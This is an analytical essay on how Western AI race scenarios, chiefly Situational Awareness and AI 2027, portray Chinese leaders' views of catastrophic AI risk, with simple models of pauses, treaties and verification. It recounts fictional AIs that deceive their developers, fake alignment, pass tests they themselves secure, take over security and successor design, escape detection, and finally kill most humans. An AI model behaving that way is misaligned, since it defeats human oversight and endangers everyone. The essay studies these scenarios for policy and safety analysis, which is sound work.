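# How Western AI race scenarios portray Chinese leaders' attitudes to catastrophic AI risk

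## What are these scenarios, and what counts as an attitude to catastrophic risk?

Since 2024, several American writers have published accounts of how the United States and China might compete to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These accounts are race scenarios, which are forecasts, stories or strategy papers that describe how states or companies compete at the frontier of AI. Their writers have to decide who leads, who steals from whom and who wins. Writers who think that people could lose control of advanced AI also have to decide what China's rulers would think of that danger and what they would do about it. The danger is called catastrophic AI risk, the risk that loss of control of an advanced AI system kills or permanently disempowers very many people.

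### Three central texts

The earliest scenario, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), is a 165-page essay published in June 2024. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and urges the United States to stay ahead of China from then on. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial stake in his forecast. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational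 Awareness"* (2024) cautioned readers that he relied on a good deal of speculation. He listed his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story released on 3 April 2025. It runs month by month from mid-2025, splits into two endings in October 2027 and follows both to 2030. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, who forecasts chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material, and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the story, credits him with the fun parts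 on its *About Us* page. The team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which players act out the development of AGI. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the story as "rigorously researched science fiction". Its readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The third text, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), is a strategy paper for people who make or advise on policy, published in March 2025 and revised in April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They recommend that states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects, keep advanced AI away from terrorists and otherwise compete in AI. They base their case for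 deterrence on a claim they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that states will sabotage any rival project that nears AI dominance or loss of control.

How much an author has to specify about Chinese leaders depends partly on genre. An essayist can write "the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) without saying what its members think. A storyteller has to decide which official does what, and in which month. Hendrycks and his co-authors need only a rival government that notices and responds to threats.

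### From AGI to loss of control

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the scenarios, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results when AI systems do AI research. A company trains a model that can write code and run experiments about as well as its own staff, then runs many thousands of copies. The copies find better training methods, which the company uses to train a better model, and that model does the next round of research faster.

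Aschenbrenner expects this loop to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a gain of five or more orders of magnitude (a factor of at least 100,000). Kokotajlo and colleagues give each stage of their story a multiplier, which is the speed of algorithmic research with AI help divided by its speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, each at about 50 times human thinking speed. This raises the multiplier only to about 50, because the supply of computer chips still limits experiments. At that rate, the company makes about a year's progress every week.

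Misalignment means that an AI system has goals other than those its developers intended. It can happen because developers don't write goals into a modern AI model directly. They reward behaviour that looks right and hope that the model learns the intended goals. In the story, OpenBrain has a written list of principles for its models, but outside a few fields where answers are easy to check, its training process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, so it rewards both. After training, Agent-4 has strong drives to succeed at its tasks and only a shallow attachment to the principles.

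Loss of control may follow, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This can happen without the system escaping. Agent-4 stays in its datacenter, but the company gives it more and more work, including cybersecurity and the design of its own successor. In one of the two endings, this continues until nobody can check what it does.

Spies matter so much in these scenarios because they can steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, without spending the months and large sums of money that the owner spent on it.

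A race would make loss of control more likely mainly because testing takes time. In the story, some OpenBrain researchers have circumstantial evidence by October 2027 that Agent-4 is working against them, and they want to stop using it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes six to four, for racing in one ending and for slowing down in the other. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a country two months ahead has no margin for safety, while a country two years ahead could devote six months to safety in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

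The reasoning makes two assumptions that a critic can deny. The first is that a lead of months would settle the contest; if coming second did little harm, there would be little reason to skimp on tests. The second is that making AI safe requires some delay, which plenty of people in the industry doubt. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that most of the people they have spoken to privately at leading AI companies do not expect to have to slow down at all.

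### Belief, tolerance and conduct

Talk of a leader's "attitude" to catastrophic AI risk conflates three things: how likely the leader thinks catastrophe is (risk belief), how much of that risk the leader will accept (risk tolerance), and what the leader does about it (risk conduct). Foreign observers mostly see conduct and hear speeches, and they have to infer belief and tolerance.

It is hard to infer leaders' attitudes to catastrophic risk from their actions alone. Suppose two leaders both put the chance of catastrophe at one in five if the race goes on. The first stops, while the second would like to stop but expects the rival to continue regardless, in which case stopping alone would forfeit the race and remove little of the danger. They act in opposite ways despite holding the same belief and perhaps having the same tolerance for risk. The second might readily sign a mutual pause, an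 agreement under which both countries slow or stop frontier AI development, but an observer who saw only that leader's datacenters would have no way to know this.

Tolerance for catastrophic risk also depends on circumstances. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They also cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Both precedents are Western, which matters when a text treats high tolerance as peculiar to Beijing.

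The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a scene, set in January 2028, in which Chinese leaders believe in the danger and race anyway. DeepCent has learned that OpenBrain's model was misaligned and suspects that its own is too, but it sees no way to slow down without falling further behind. The Party leadership orders it to adopt a quick technical fix that everyone present thinks will probably work. *AI 2027* attributes this choice to wishful thinking.

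The word "reckless" could describe at least three attitudes among Chinese leaders in these scenarios. A leader may be unaware, either because they have never heard the case for danger or because they heard it and did not believe it. A leader may be indifferent, and consider victory or the regime's survival worth the danger. Or a leader may be aware but trapped, convinced of the danger and unhappy about it but unwilling to be the only one who stops.

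All three leaders approve the next training run, but the distinction matters for policy because different things would change their minds. Good evidence of misalignment might persuade an unaware leader to stop. It wouldn't persuade an indifferent one, who already accepts that the risk is real and would respond, if at all, to a threat or to losing the means to continue. A trapped leader needs some assurance that the other side will stop too, so a rival's refusal to negotiate makes stopping harder.

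People also move between these categories. In the story, the Party leaders of January 2028 start out trapped and end up closer to unaware, because someone who can't risk stopping has a strong reason to listen to the most reassuring expert. Hundreds of such experts on both sides of the Pacific claim to have a fix that works.

### Whose attitude?

Attitudes to catastrophic risk belong to particular people or groups, and "China" is too broad a category to have one. Aschenbrenner mostly writes of "the CCP" as a single competitor. Hendrycks and his co-authors reason about states in general, so their argument would apply to any government. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes it, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it, which could endanger its rivals, or loses control, which could endanger everyone.

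Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario has a larger cast. The General Secretary, who heads the Party, is at the top. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012, but the story doesn't name the character. Below him, hawks and doves argue within the Party leadership. In August 2027 the hawks want action against Taiwan and the doves want another attempt to steal American model weights, so doves don't necessarily worry about misalignment. The intelligence agencies carry out the thefts. A group of "safetyists" warns the General Secretary about misalignment. DeepCent represents DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other real companies, and by 2027 the state has gathered the country's best AI researchers into a collective led by DeepCent. The Party therefore decides what to do when DeepCent's staff come to suspect their model.

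A sentence that begins "China believes" may describe an engineer's fear, a General Secretary's calculation or a spy agency's standing orders. These can differ, and in a crisis the differences would determine much of what happens.

### Forecast and recommendation

*AI 2027* is a forecast, so its depiction of leaders racing is not advice to race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give predictive accuracy as their goal in the introduction, and in the appendices they decline to endorse many of the choices in either ending, although they think slowing down is better than racing. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. What Chinese leaders do in the race ending is therefore closer to what the writers expected.

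The AI Futures Project made no actual recommendation until July 2026, when Axios reported its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, gave policy advice from the start. Their descriptions of Beijing are premises for that advice, so an error in them would carry over into the policy.

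The forecast becomes less certain as the story goes on. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the chapters up to the end of 2026 on trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027 they give roughly their median guess and add that events could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. On its website, the AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Every scene in which Chinese leaders confront the possibility of misalignment comes later.

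## What does Situational Awareness assume about the Chinese leadership?

Aschenbrenner makes most of his case about China in one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail". It has no Chinese characters and says very little about what anyone in Beijing thinks. Instead he argues about how a government in Beijing's position would behave once it understood AGI. The argument goes roughly like this:

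1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and a lead of months may be enough.
2. The CCP has not yet grasped this.
3. It will grasp it within a few years, as AI improves and spending on it grows.
4. It will then mount an all-out effort to build AGI.
5. That effort could succeed, because China can outbuild the United States and steal its research.
6. In a close race neither side could afford much caution, and no treaty would hold.

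Situational Awareness therefore argues that the United States has to get well ahead and stay there, and that Washington can offer China a deal once China knows it has lost.

### Waking up

When Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024, American companies had bet far more on AI than Chinese ones, which he took as a sign that the CCP had not noticed what was coming. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he writes that the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet". "AGI-pilled" is San Francisco slang for convinced that AGI is near. He calls this the saving grace of American security, since it means Chinese spies are not yet trying their hardest. He sounded less sure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), where he said he was "really uncertain" about how seriously China was taking AGI.

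*Situational Awareness* expects the Party to recognise AGI's importance for the same reasons as Washington: each year's models will be much better than the last, AI will start to automate software engineering, and investors will value some companies at $10 trillion. *The Project*, the chapter that predicts a government-run American AGI programme, says China will probably have launched a formidable effort of its own by about 2026 or 2027.

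Aschenbrenner's evidence for this is mostly analogy. Google looked hopelessly behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but a year and a half later it was a serious competitor. In February 2020 most of the world ignored Covid, and within weeks Congress had committed more than a tenth of American GDP to fighting it. These cases show that a large organization can neglect something for a long time and then react forcefully. But Google's business was already AI, and a pandemic kills people even if their government ignores it. Patel asked why a 60-year-old Party official would look at a better coding assistant and decide to redirect a country's electricity. Aschenbrenner agreed that this was "a really key question" and answered that the trend lines would become clearer, and that Chinese leaders think a great deal about national power.

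"Waking up" is also ambiguous, because a leader could wake up to the power of AGI, to its danger, or to both. When Aschenbrenner introduces the idea in *Situational Awareness*, he means that the CCP will realize what falling behind would do to its position in the world. He doesn't mention misalignment there. A leadership that woke up only to AGI's power would have a strong motive to build it and no particular reason to be careful. Yet a few pages later, when he considers a treaty, he imagines both governments taking the safety risks seriously as well. He never explains how the Chinese leadership comes to do so. Perhaps recognizing AGI's power would lead it to worry about losing control of a system strong enough to win wars, but governments have often valued a weapon for years before they worried about accidents with it.

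Patel asked whether Chinese researchers could be convinced of the dangers, since many of them have studied in the West or have colleagues there. "Will they be in charge though?" Aschenbrenner replied. He expects AI to take over researchers' jobs in both the US and China, leaving decisions to a few politicians, generals and security officials. If he is right, Chinese scientists' fears matter only insofar as they reach the leadership early.

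### An all-out effort

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes much more about whether China could compete than about whether it would choose to. His figures date from early 2024, when China could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip, but he thought China could tolerate this because chips make up only part of the cost of a datacenter. He expected electricity to be harder to obtain, and China had the advantage there because it had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

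Situational Awareness argues that, without Chinese espionage, American companies would be far enough ahead in algorithms to make up for a Chinese cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But it also argues that Chinese spies could easily steal those algorithms, and later the model weights. It cites the indictment of a Google employee who allegedly got AI code past the company's monitoring by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting the notes as PDFs.

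Even if all of this is correct, it shows only that Chinese leaders would have the means to race, which leaves open whether they would be willing to. Aschenbrenner gives that question two sentences. He writes that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might decide that AI threatens the CCP and regulate it so heavily that the industry stalls, but that he "wouldn't count on it."

He offers no argument for that last remark. It is still sensible as advice on security, because American companies that lock up their model weights will waste only some money and researchers' time if the Chinese effort never comes, whereas they may lose everything if it comes and the weights are unprotected. But the case against negotiating relies on the remark as a forecast of Chinese behaviour, and as a forecast it is weak. A government that passes up a treaty because it assumes the other side will race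 may suffer badly if the assumption is wrong.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a dictator watch every citizen and command a police force that never disobeys. The Chinese Communist Party cares so much about control that it would surely want such a system, but for the same reason it ought to be alarmed by one that might not obey. It is therefore odd that he dismisses the possibility of such alarm. He does not try to answer the empirical question of which consideration would weigh more in Beijing.

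### Would China be less careful?

Aschenbrenner's best-known line about Chinese caution in *Situational Awareness* is conditional. If China steals the weights of an AI system that can do AI research, it can start its own intelligence explosion, and if its leaders are "willing to apply less caution" than the Americans, they could get to superintelligence first. He does not say here that they are willing. Some of the caution he has in mind is also not worth having, since he includes "unreasonable regulation and delay". A Chinese company that got its power plant approved in a month would be applying less caution in his sense.

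He goes further elsewhere. In *Lock Down the Labs* he imagines the same theft and writes that the CCP "may well" race through the intelligence explosion, skipping the safety precautions that a responsible American project would hope to take. In *The Project* he warns that after such a theft Americans would be "at the mercy of" the safety precautions of China and North Korea, which implies that he expects those precautions to be poor. In a footnote there, he assumes that China can apply less caution. With Patel he moved between the two positions, saying at one point that the Chinese "may have less caution" and, some twenty minutes later, when describing a close race, that they are "willing to throw all caution to the wind".

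Aschenbrenner only sometimes qualifies with an "if" his claim that Chinese leaders would skip precautions. He never claims that they are reckless by nature. The one reason he gives is that a few months' lead could decide the military balance, and he acknowledges that this applies equally to Washington. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", through its own intelligence explosion. He is not especially confident in American officials either. When Patel asked why anyone should expect the people in charge of a government project to be thoughtful about misalignment, he replied that "they might not be".

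Situational Awareness attributes high risk tolerance to a situation that both governments would share, so its claim that China will cut corners applies to the United States too.

### The fear of dictatorship

Aschenbrenner's main worry about a Chinese victory is that the leadership would succeed in using superintelligence to make its rule permanent. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." The essay describes millions of robotic police under a single leader, lie detectors good enough to find every dissenter, and an army that could never stage a coup. Past dictatorships ended because rulers died, soldiers rebelled or successors had doubts. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence need not end in any of these ways, and he told Patel that no Gorbachev could have risen through such a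 system.

The fear of a permanent CCP dictatorship is hard to reconcile with the idea of a CCP that skips every precaution. The dictatorship requires AI systems that do exactly what the Party wants, so the Party would have to have solved the problem of control. If it had skipped the safety work, the more likely result would be police robots that nobody, including the Party, controlled. It is reasonable to fear both outcomes, but they are alternatives, so evidence that Beijing is careless about AI makes the dictatorship less likely.

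Aschenbrenner writes that, on a historical view, the greatest existential risk from AGI is that people will use it to invent new means of mass killing, such as silent bioweapons or mosquito-sized drones. He ranks loss of control lower, citing the difficulty of controlling superhuman AI as a further reason to want time.

"I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness, before listing the Party's record of repression as grounds for assuming the worst. He also allows that a CCP with superintelligence might leave other countries alone. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner, who grew up in Germany, said he could follow German debates through the newspapers but found China "impenetrable". He had no real sense of how an average member of its elite thinks, and this worried him.

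It should worry readers of Situational Awareness too, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is designed to need very little knowledge of China. If any government in China's position would race, readers don't need to know what the Chinese leadership is like. The argument then depends on whether that position really leaves a government no choice.

### Why he thinks a treaty would fail

*Situational Awareness* depends most on its argument against a treaty, which takes up one paragraph and a footnote. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful", but his argument doesn't require reckless leaders. He grants, for the sake of argument, that both governments believe in AGI firmly enough to fear it. But he says both will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for ever, so the same belief will also make them want to win.

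American and Soviet leaders knew what nuclear superiority was worth and still signed arms control agreements, so knowing the value of superiority doesn't by itself rule out a treaty. Aschenbrenner argues that those agreements were safe to sign because cheating gained so little. Speaking to Patel, he imagined a treaty that cuts the world's stock of warheads from 60,000 to 10,000. A country that secretly built another 10,000 would not be much better off, since its rival could still destroy it. But if the limit were zero, one hidden bomb would change the balance of power completely. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a crash programme that gives the cheat a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Aschenbrenner's historical example is Germany's rapid build-up of its air force in the 1930s, when its neighbours had largely disarmed.

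Situational Awareness compares a mutual pause just before an intelligence explosion to an arms control treaty that limits each side to zero nuclear weapons. Either side might win the whole contest with three months of secret work, and each would know this and know that the other knew it.

Patel objected that a pause in AI might be easier to police than nuclear disarmament. A datacenter that uses as much power as a large city can't be moved or hidden from satellites, and a cruise missile can destroy it if its owner is cheating. Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability was what frightened him. A country about to lose would be tempted to bomb its rival's datacenters, and the United States might have to protect its own by threatening nuclear war, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did over West Berlin.

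This is a good reason to fear a close race, but it doesn't answer Patel. A treaty needs some way to stop a country that cheats, and Aschenbrenner had just agreed that such a way existed.

He could have answered better with a point he had made half an hour earlier about datacenters in the Middle East. He had said it is hard to tell a datacenter that trains new models from one that only runs existing models for customers. A satellite can photograph the building and estimate its power use, but it can't see what the chips are computing. Copies of existing models drive an intelligence explosion, and in a footnote to *Lock Down the Labs* he predicts overwhelming pressure to use customers' datacenters for one. A government could therefore honour a ban on new training runs and still begin the explosion in datacenters that the treaty didn't restrict. Satellites alone would not close that gap, but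 on-site inspectors or a cap on the total number of chips might.

### Is winning worth having?

A deeper objection concerns whether reaching AGI first is desirable, and it would apply even if verification were impossible. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". He was writing about the commission, not Aschenbrenner, but if he is right, the treaty argument has a gap. Aschenbrenner assumes that a leader who understands AGI will want to reach it first, but a leader who expected the winner to lose control of it would not.

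Whether a leader would gain by cheating on a pause depends heavily on how likely they think loss of control is. Suppose both countries have paused and one leader is considering a crash programme. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the programme ends in loss of control, *W* how much better victory would be than the pause, and *C* how much worse catastrophe would be. Assume, in favour of cheating, that the programme wins outright if control holds. The expected gain from cheating is then (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*, which is positive only if *p* is smaller than *W*/(*W* + *C*). If *C* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%. Above that, even a perfectly selfish leader who was certain of getting away with it would keep to the pause.

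Whether understanding the stakes leads someone to race depends on which stakes they see and how large they think those stakes are. Aschenbrenner's conclusion follows only if leaders take the danger seriously, but not so seriously that they think the benefits are no longer worth pursuing. He may well believe that informed people will reach this view, since he has reached it himself. In *Superalignment*, he calls the control of superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and says that he is not a doomer.

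The best reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf is that a pause requires both leaders to fear the risk and to know that the other does too. An American president who put the risk at 30% but suspected that Xi put it at 2% would be trapped, in the sense used earlier, and would race. The evidence may never be good enough to bring the two estimates together. Aschenbrenner told Patel that in many of the scariest scenarios the evidence about alignment is ambiguous. Each leader could then believe what suits him and suspect the other of doing the same.

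This reply is strong, but it shows that a treaty would be difficult and would depend on what leaders come to believe, not that it is fanciful. Beliefs can change, and Aschenbrenner himself expects frightening demonstrations of AI within a few years. In *The Project*, his examples are AI that helps novices make bioweapons and AI that hacks critical systems by itself, and he expects them to persuade Washington to build AGI faster. That is plausible for those examples, which show what AI can do for its owner. A system that visibly turned on its developers would be a different kind of evidence, and he doesn't consider how either government would react to it. The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise finds him too pessimistic about international collaboration and says that he never adequately considers a pause, though its larger complaint is that his national security framing is itself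 dangerous.

### The lead and the deal

Aschenbrenner has ruled out an agreement between equals, so he proposes one in which the United States is clearly ahead. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that the two-year lead he wants for safety would also let the United States make China a generous offer. Once it is clear that the United States and its allies will win, he thinks they should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and should share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. In *The Project* he compares a broader version of the offer, open to non-democracies in general, to the bargain of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that accept it would give up their own superintelligence projects.

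Speaking to Patel, he added that the two sides might agree on a fixed ratio of computing power and use AI systems to enforce it. He argued that such enforcement would work now, though it would have failed before, because a country that starts two years behind can cheat for three months and still be losing, so it no longer benefits from breakout.

The Chinese leaders who accept this deal are cautious rather than reckless. They admit to themselves in time that they have lost, and they prefer a safe second place to a gamble. Aschenbrenner says that they will be "very scared of what's going to happen". But he also thinks that a country facing permanent defeat has a tremendous incentive to strike first, and that incentive is greatest when China knows that it has lost. When Patel asked why China wouldn't simply invade Taiwan or blow up a datacenter in Arizona, Aschenbrenner conceded that it might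 attack the datacenter and that an invasion would look appealing.

Beijing would also have to trust the promise. Aschenbrenner says that superintelligence gives its owners complete dominance over everyone else and a "terrible temptation" to use it. He trusts American institutions to resist that temptation. Chinese leaders would have to trust them too, and could not retaliate if that trust was misplaced. When Patel asked whether the promise would be credible, Aschenbrenner said that AI systems (presumably American ones) would help to enforce it, and the two moved on.

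The deal is available only to a country with a long lead, and most of the measures that Aschenbrenner thought would secure one have not happened. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found most of those about technology and infrastructure on track or supported by the evidence. The political programme had fared worse. American AI companies had not merged their efforts, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the verdict is provisional. But if the long lead never comes, the plan has nothing to offer Beijing, because Aschenbrenner proposes no deal for a close race.

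## What do Chinese leaders do in AI 2027 when they learn that AI may be misaligned?

Aschenbrenner barely characterizes China's rulers, because his argument applies to any government in their position. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a story, so its General Secretary has tastes, advisers and fears. He comes to AI late, presides over the theft of an American model, and by autumn 2027 wants Washington to agree to a pause. China is never ahead, which affects almost everything he does.

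### Waking up, and stealing Agent-2

At the start of AI 2027, the General Secretary wants China to build up physical manufacturing and avoid "American post-industrial decadence", and he is suspicious of software companies. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, from a mixture of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. Hawks in the Party warn the General Secretary that he can't keep ignoring the AI race, and he gives in.

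In AI 2027, China's General Secretary gradually nationalises AI research. Companies begin by sharing ideas, then share model weights and divide work between their datacenters. Within about a year, the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds the collective a huge datacenter in a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and sends more than 80% of new AI chips there.

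In the AI 2027 chapter "China Wakes Up", China's leaders recognize the power of AI, but nobody raises misalignment and no safety faction opposes the hawks. The General Secretary appears to be unaware of the danger at this stage because no one has explained it to him.

Chinese intelligence officers think they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, since the company would tighten its security afterwards. They decide to wait for a better model than Agent-1, despite the risk of waiting too long. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because the Chinese have closed the zone's external connections.

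OpenBrain's safety team had already found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Chinese spies were among the few people who knew what the model could do, so Beijing may have known this too, but AI 2027 gives no sign that anyone there hesitated. Beijing's behavior looks less reckless when compared with that of OpenBrain, which kept Agent-2 from the public but went on using it to build the next model.

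Kokotajlo later told an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that such a theft was "quite plausible."

### Beijing asks for a treaty

In August 2027 both governments realize that an intelligence explosion has begun. China has 10% of the world's compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but AI speeds up DeepCent's research 10 times and OpenBrain's 25 times, so the gap will probably grow. The Party's doves and hawks disagree only about whether to close it with another theft, perhaps by people who physically enter a datacenter, or with action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

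China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. AI 2027 attributes the approach to China's fear of losing the race. The worries about misalignment that month are in Washington, where the President wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side, a few officials plan for an AI that goes rogue, and diplomats ask whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of misalignment. The administration still prefers lengthening its lead to signing a treaty, and it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters.

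In October a whistleblower leaks an OpenBrain memo about Agent-4's misalignment to the *New York Times*. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins in, along with India, Israel and Russia. This is weak evidence that Chinese leaders are concerned about AI, because a country that is behind loses little by asking the one ahead to stop. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have also been stirring up American opposition to AI for years.

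### "Genuinely scared"

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and by November 2027 has built its successor, Agent-5. DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary is frightened that the United States could soon use AI to bring about regime change in China. He is also "genuinely scared" by what China's own safetyists have told him about misalignment. He proposes a treaty to pause and is ready to make unprecedented concessions to get it. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but the President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning, and the race continues.

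This is the only scene in the story where a Chinese leader both believes in the danger and tries to stop the race because of it. The scene is very short, and AI 2027 doesn't say what the concessions were, what the safetyists told him, or whether he would have made the offer without them.

The General Secretary would probably have wanted a pause even if he dismissed the safetyists' warnings. Suppose winning the race is worth *W* to a leader, losing is worth −*W*, and a pause is worth zero. Let *p* be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe, which is worth −*C*, and let *q* be his chance of winning if it doesn't. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)*W* − *pC*, which is negative if *q* is below one half, even when *p* is zero. The General Secretary is three months behind with about half of OpenBrain's compute, so his *q* is probably below one half.

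The President's refusal is more informative. If he thinks he has a 90% chance of winning and that catastrophe would be nine times as bad as defeat, racing makes sense for him only if he puts the risk of catastrophe below about 8%. So he either thinks the risk is small or is willing to accept a large one.

The narrator tells readers that the General Secretary is scared. A real president would see only the offer, and might reasonably take it for a stalling tactic by a losing country. But OpenBrain's leaders don't question his sincerity, and their argument would apply equally well to a sincere rival.

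AI 2027 does not mention the General Secretary's fear again. By the middle of 2028, Chinese AIs are persuading Beijing that it needs new weapons against the Americans, while Agent-5 persuades Washington that it needs them against China. Both countries let AI design and manage their arms factories. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. The two misaligned AIs have designed it to serve themselves, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone. According to the narrator, people probably last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, the month after the General Secretary made his offer.

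### The quick fix

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks down Agent-4, gathers proof that it has been lying, and replaces it with a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The company loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. Meanwhile, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to sell most of the compute of five other American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent.

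In AI 2027, China's leaders expect the United States to gain a permanent lead. They want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they can't get one. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a merged international project and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two governments agree to none of these, because neither wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technical means of monitoring the other.

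In an appendix, AI 2027 discusses ways to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. They are better than Aschenbrenner supposed when he argued that three months of secret work could win the race. The simplest is for both countries to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. Each would assume that the other had hidden a few, but compute limits the pace of AI research, so a hidden cluster with 5% of the original chips could do research only about 5% as fast. Such a ban would be extremely costly, and over the years it would favour whichever side was better at smuggling, but it would make a sudden secret breakout much harder.

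A month later DeepCent comes to suspect its own model, and the Party leadership orders the fast remedy that *AI 2027* attributes to wishful thinking. The plan is somewhat more sensible than that suggests, because DeepCent hopes to find both a training method that works and a set of tests that would expose the misalignment if the method failed. But DeepCent is poorly equipped to judge whether the remedy worked. Its existing tests are probably observations of the model's behaviour and some basic AI lie detectors, and it has even less expertise in aligning AGI than OpenBrain had the previous August, when OpenBrain had about ten such specialists working on its secret models.

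Oddly, the Chinese leadership seems more frightened of misalignment in the ending where the evidence is weaker. In the race ending, the case against Agent-4 remains circumstantial, but the General Secretary is scared. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has caught copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies and DeepCent knows about it, but the Party chooses a remedy mainly because it is quick. Kokotajlo and colleagues may just not have bothered to write the frightened scene twice. The difference makes psychological sense, though. China's leaders can more easily believe the safetyists when DeepCent is three months behind, because a pause would help China anyway. Once DeepCent has drawn level, believing them means giving up a tie.

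### An American warning

The two governments meet again in June 2028. By then China has a superhuman model, DeepCent-2. The Party did not fully trust its AIs at first, but DeepCent-2 now advises the government, works inside the military and has produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. The American superhuman model, Safer-4, strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese this and offer to prove it if China lets them examine DeepCent-2's weights.

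Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse to hand over DeepCent-2's weights. The US probably wouldn't have handed over Safer-4's weights on a Chinese diplomat's word either, and American cyberattacks had been slowing China's AI progress by 40% that February. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own datacenters. China accepts, which suggests that its leaders are not indifferent to the danger. It has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those datacenters, and the talks stall.

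By this point Chinese leaders have almost no way to find out the truth. They would need machines and software that DeepCent-2 had never touched, and people who could interpret the results without its help. In January, when the model's makers still distrusted it, the leaders settled for the quick remedy. Their mistake in June results mostly from that choice.

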